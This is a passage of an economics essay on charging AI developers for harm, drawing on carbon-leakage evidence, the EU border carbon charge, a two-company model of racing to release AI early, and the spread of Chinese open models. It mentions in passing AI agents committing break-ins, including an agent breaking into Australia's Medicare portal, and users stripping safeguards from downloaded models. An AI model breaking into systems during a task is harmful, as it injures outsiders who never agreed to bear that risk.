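leakage rate = increase in harm abroad ÷ decrease in harm at home

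If a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 20 percent. Part of the leakage comes from factories that relocate or lose orders. The rest occurs because the country burns less coal, which lowers the world price and leads other countries to burn more. AI might have a similar problem with chips, since rivals can buy the ones that a taxed developer doesn't.

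Leakage from an AI charge, meaning the increase in harm abroad as a share of the reduction at home, could exceed 100 percent. Suppose the charge causes a domestic developer to lose 10 million agent runs, and its agents commit one break-in per million runs, so its break-ins fall by 10. If all the runs move to a foreign developer with three break-ins per million, that developer's break-ins rise by 30, and the leakage rate is 300 percent. If only a fifth of the runs move, the rate is 60 percent and the charge still reduces total break-ins.

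Even without leakage, a country acting alone gets little of the benefit when the harm is global. Suppose a country with 5 percent of the world's people adopts a charge that costs it $1 billion and reduces expected losses from AI disasters by $4 billion worldwide. If those losses would have fallen evenly on everyone, the country gains $200 million, which leaves it $800 million worse off after the cost of the charge, while the rest of the world gains $3.8 billion at no cost.

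### How much carbon has leaked?

Carbon pricing has spread despite both problems. Carbon prices covered 7 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2010 and now cover about 30 percent, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts all greenhouse gases and puts the share at just over 29 percent. It lists 87 taxes and trading systems, which raised more than $107 billion in 2025.

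The average carbon price is nearly $21 per tonne where emissions are priced, which is consistent with Barrage and Nordhaus's average of about $6 over all emissions. Prices differ widely between regions. The average is $68 in Europe and Central Asia, which collects more than 85 percent of carbon pricing revenue, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

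Industry has moved less than such large differences in price might suggest. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 25 studies, most of which used economic models to predict leakage, and found an average rate of 14 percent. Studies of observed data have found less. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's trading system had shifted manufacturing out of Europe, but permits were cheap for most of the period they studied, and factories got many of them free. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found some leakage from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. For countries with targets under the treaty, the carbon in imports from countries without targets rose by about 8 percent.

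These low rates may not carry over to AI. Steel is heavy and a steelworks lasts for decades, whereas a business can switch to a foreign AI service in an afternoon if its software works with that service. Developers are less mobile than their customers because they need specialised staff, large data centres and a reliable supply of electricity. An AI charge would therefore probably drive away customers sooner than developers.

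### What a steel importer owes

The EU addresses leakage by charging for the carbon emitted in making certain imports. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. Imports since 1 January 2026 have incurred a charge, which importers will start paying in February 2027. They will pay by buying certificates whose price is tied to that of EU carbon permits.

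EU producers still receive some permits free, so importers get a matching reduction. For each tonne of a product, the calculation is roughly:

charge = (emissions − free allowance) × EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad

The free allowance is a benchmark for efficient production multiplied by a percentage that falls from 97.5% in 2026 to 51.5% in 2030 and zero in 2034. Suppose the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the carbon price stays at €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the exporting country has no carbon price.

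| Charge per tonne of steel | 2026 | 2030 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant that emits 2 tonnes | €48 | €96 | €150 |
| Plant that emits 1 tonne | 0 | €21 | €75 |

If the dirtier plant had paid its own government €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer would owe €130 in 2034 instead of €150. The deduction gives exporting countries a reason to tax carbon themselves, since otherwise the EU gets the money.

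An importer without verified figures from the plant must use a default value plus a mark-up, which reaches 30 percent for most products in 2028. With a default of 2.2 tonnes, the importer would owe about €215 in 2034. The dirtier plant in the table could save its customer €65 per tonne by letting an approved verifier inspect it. The arrangement works like the default coal tax with rebates, except that the plant is in another country.

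Branger and Quirion found that border charges cut the average predicted leakage from 14 to 6 percent. Some leakage remains because a foreign plant pays no border charge on the steel it sells elsewhere, and because a manufacturer can avoid the charge by exporting finished goods. For example, a car made abroad from dirty steel enters the EU without a carbon charge. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium. Russia has challenged the whole scheme at the World Trade Organization.

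### What could a border official see?

A government could find out roughly how much a foreign AI developer sells in its country, even though the model runs on computers abroad and sends its answers over a network. Officials can't weigh those answers at a port as they can steel, but the developer could report its local agent runs. Similar rules already exist for foreign companies that sell digital services to European consumers, which have to charge value-added tax at the rate in the customer's country.

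The equivalent of the steel plant's emissions is harder to obtain. Suppose a developer's tests cause $100 million of damage to strangers around the world in a year, and a fifth of its sales are in Europe. Europe could assign a fifth of the damage, $20 million, to those sales. If the developer had already paid $5 million of that share in compensation or charges elsewhere, it would owe the remaining $15 million. Unlike an ordinary sales tax, this method would count damage from prototypes that were never sold, provided the developer sold something else in Europe.

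European officials would need to know about the $100 million of damage, and the developer would hold most of the records, as under a domestic charge. Europe could set a high default charge for developers that refused outside assessors, and many would probably find it cheaper to admit them. A Chinese or American government that regarded the records as a security secret might forbid its developers to admit assessors, and the default charge would then become a tariff on those developers.

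The form of the charge also matters in trade law. In 1998, World Trade Organization members promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they repeatedly renewed that promise. A domestic tax that treated local and foreign models alike would be easier to defend than a customs duty on foreign models.

A country can also only impose a border charge when a developer sells there. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the harm reached Australia without anyone there buying the model. Australia could make access to its market depend on how developers test their models, but it can't charge a developer that has no Australian customers.

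### Taxes that voters repealed

A government that solves the measurement problem still has to keep the charge in place. Black and colleagues call both full and partial reform of fuel prices "difficult politically", but find that governments could compensate poor households with a small part of the revenue. Subsidizing fuel is an inefficient way to help the poor, since the poorest fifth of households receive only 8 cents of each dollar spent on explicit subsidies.

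Australia introduced a carbon price of A$23 per tonne in July 2012 and used more than half of the revenue to compensate households through tax cuts and higher benefits. Tony Abbott won the 2013 election promising to "axe the tax", and parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014. Households kept most of the compensation after the repeal, but it had not persuaded enough of them to support the tax.

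Canada linked the charge to compensation more explicitly. Its federal fuel charge began in 2019, and the government returned about 90 percent of the revenue directly to households. A family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 in 2024–25. According to Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, most households got back more than they paid in the charge itself, though economists disputed the policy's wider costs. The government still ended the charge in April 2025. According to H2 Bulletin, this was the main reason the world's carbon tax revenue fell by 20 percent that year.

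Surveys suggest why rebates didn't save Canada's consumer carbon tax. Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) studied Canada and Switzerland, which returns some of its carbon revenue through a discount on health insurance. They found that the payments did little to increase support and that many people underestimated how much they received. The tax was easier to notice than the rebate because drivers saw the price of petrol every week.

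An AI charge would have less money to return to households. If it raised $10 billion a year in the United States, each household would get about $75. Its benefit would also be harder to notice than the cleaner air from a fuel tax, because people would see only years without a disaster. Opponents could say that no disaster would have happened anyway, and supporters couldn't prove them wrong. If a disaster did happen, the same opponents could say the charge had failed.

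But Canada kept its carbon price for large industrial plants when it dropped the one for consumers. Emissions trading systems, which mostly charge companies, raised more than 70 percent of the world's carbon-pricing revenue in 2025. An AI charge on a handful of developers would look more like an industrial carbon price than a petrol tax, so it might last longer. The government could spend the money on repairs for victims of break-ins, who would then have a reason to defend the charge.

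A modest charge might also be worthwhile. Black and colleagues estimate that ending explicit fuel subsidies and closing half the remaining gap to efficient prices would cut emissions by 35 percent, compared with 46 percent for full reform. If the cheapest precautions against AI break-ins also prevent the most harm, a charge at half the efficient level could achieve more than half the benefit.

### Two developers and the reward for going first

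Companies and governments often object that restraint at home lets a rival take the lead. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when competition makes companies release AI too early. In their two-period model, each of two companies can release its system immediately or test it first and decide later. If a system proves unsafe, the company withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A company that releases first keeps more than half of the later market.

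Suppose there is a 55 percent chance that the technology is unsafe. The two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and testing always reveals which. Safe systems earn $100 million per period in total, and an unsafe release costs $100 million in liability. If both companies release at the same time, they split the profit or the liability equally. If only one company releases in the first period, it keeps 80 percent of the market in the second. The table shows what one company expects to earn.

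| Expected profit, millions of dollars | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 22.5 | 9 |
| Company releases early | 26 | 17.5 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each company earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so both release early and earn $17.5 million each. If both had waited, they would have earned $22.5 million each and the public would have avoided a 55 percent chance of harm.

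If the first company to release kept only 70 percent of the market, releasing early while the rival waited would pay $21.5 million, less than if both waited. But waiting while the rival released early would pay only $13.5 million, so a company that expected its rival to release early would release early too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. If the first company kept only 60 percent, both would wait.

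They find that similar systems make the race more likely. If one company's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so each has more to gain from winning customers first. Poor testing can instead make each company wait to learn from the other's release, even when the two would earn more in total by going ahead.

Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability so that a company pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefits. If customers gain as much as the company earns, the company should pay for half of the harm. Full liability would make the company too cautious, because it doesn't collect the customers' gains. Companies would still race to be first, so the paper also recommends that governments reduce the advantage of going first, for example by supporting open models and giving academics access to computing power. Where this isn't enough, Choi and colleagues see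 a case for direct regulation like the EU's AI Act.

### When only one country charges

Choi and colleagues discuss countries only in their closing remarks, but their example also applies to two companies in different countries. Suppose one country charges $10 million for an early release. Its company now waits, because it earns $9 million by waiting and would earn only $7.5 million by releasing early alongside its rival. The rival releases early alone and earns $26 million. The public still faces a 55 percent chance of harm, so the leakage is complete. If both countries impose the charge, both companies wait and earn more than they did in the race.

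If going first secures only 70 percent of the market, however, one country's charge is enough to stop the race. The company facing the charge waits, and its rival then prefers to wait too, because it would earn $21.5 million by releasing alone and $22.5 million by waiting.

Much of the argument about rivalry between states therefore concerns how much a lead is worth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which states care more about relative power than safety and each underinvests in AI safety. This assumes that safety work slows progress. Babic and Wong (2026) think AI competition is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. In a stag hunt, cooperation is stable once everyone expects it, as in the 70 percent case.

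Lian and Schaab's unpublished manuscript, *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition* (2026), directly addresses rivalry between governments. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as showing how strategic interactions between countries shape their incentives to regulate.

In a column on interest.co.nz, the economist Kenneth Rogoff argues that a permanent race is a recipe for disaster if China can eventually copy or steal every American breakthrough. Fast copying also makes a lead less valuable, which weakens the reason to race. But a government that expected even a short lead to bring a decisive military advantage would still face the prisoner's dilemma.

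### Does regulation hand the lead to China?

Senator Ted Cruz has said that the way to beat China is to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as an example of the national-security language that officials and companies use to resist rules at home. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that international AI rules would mostly restrain the United States, because China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements and avoiding their obligations.

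ITIF, a technology policy think tank, adds in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) that Western companies spend money and engineers' time on compliance while Chinese rivals face "no comparable burden at home". But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China has regulated AI seriously since 2021, with rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and, from 2023, generative AI, and has remained competitive. Lawfare likewise calls it a fallacy that domestic regulation holds developers back.

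China's example shows that an industry can grow under regulation, but it is weaker evidence about whether one can grow under a charge for harm. China wrote its 2023 rules mainly to control the content that models produce for the Chinese public. A Chinese developer could obey every rule and still pay nothing when its agent hacks a foreign company.

The opposing view is that a large market can set terms for everyone who wants to sell there. This is called the Brussels effect, because companies have often found it cheaper to follow EU rules worldwide than to make a separate product for Europe. Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a year in Europe and must spend $200 million on better security for its tests to keep selling there. It will pay. If it earns only $100 million in Australia, and only Australia requires the same security, it would leave Australia instead.

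The effect should be strongest for precautions that a developer can't confine to one region. A developer can switch on a fraud filter for European users only, but it tests a new model once for the whole world. If Europe required sealed test environments, they would also protect Hugging Face and Medicare. According to ProMarket, letting each country keep its own rules works well when compliance is cheap and economies of scale are small. AI has very large economies of scale, which gives developers a reason to want common rules.

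Europe may no longer have this power. Lancieri's *AI regulation* predicts that neither the EU nor the United States, acting alone, will manage to impose its AI rules on others, because companies can evade the rules or leave instead of complying. Mok's *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that Europe has to move beyond exporting regulation and build its own technological strength. A developer's threat to leave is also more serious than a steel exporter's if European businesses depend on the developer's model and have no local substitute.

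Governments may also exempt themselves. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes using charges to slow the race between companies, but concedes that national AI programmes could bypass its voluntary regulator.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

Controlling access to its market gives a government little power over a developer that gives its model away. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models. Lawfare describes these models as the most readily available substitute when the United States cuts off access to its own, and notes that developers in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built on the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

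A charge on domestic services could push customers towards these models. Suppose a task costs $10 on a domestic service and does $3 of harm to outsiders. Running a downloaded model on rented computers costs $11 and does $5 of harm, because users can remove its safeguards. Without a charge, the customer uses the domestic service, and the total cost to society is $13. A $3 charge on that service raises its price to $13, so the customer switches to the downloaded model and the total cost rises to $16.

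The government could fix this by charging $5 to the cloud companies that rent out the computers. These companies have known addresses and bill by the hour, though they would need to know which model each customer ran. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, which looks for issues where harm or activity crosses borders, finds strong benefits from governing computing providers internationally. Otherwise, customers could rent from a provider in a country with no charge. Customs could collect a charge on chips instead, but it would have the same faults as any tax on computing power, and a company that already owned enough chips would escape it.

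Choi and colleagues want governments to support open models because a good free alternative makes it less valuable to release a proprietary system first. A country that taxed or banned Chinese open models might therefore reduce misuse but intensify the race between its own developers.

A charge on customers would not stop a criminal in a third country from using a downloaded model to attack a European hospital, because he buys nothing in Europe. For models with very dangerous abilities, the decision that matters is whether to release them, and only the developer's own government can easily control that decision. Choi and colleagues suggest that avoiding a global race may require the United States and China to cooperate through agreements like those on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. China's government has shown that it can regulate its developers when it wants to, and it has a reason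 to restrict the most dangerous releases because a criminal could use the same model against a bank in Shanghai.
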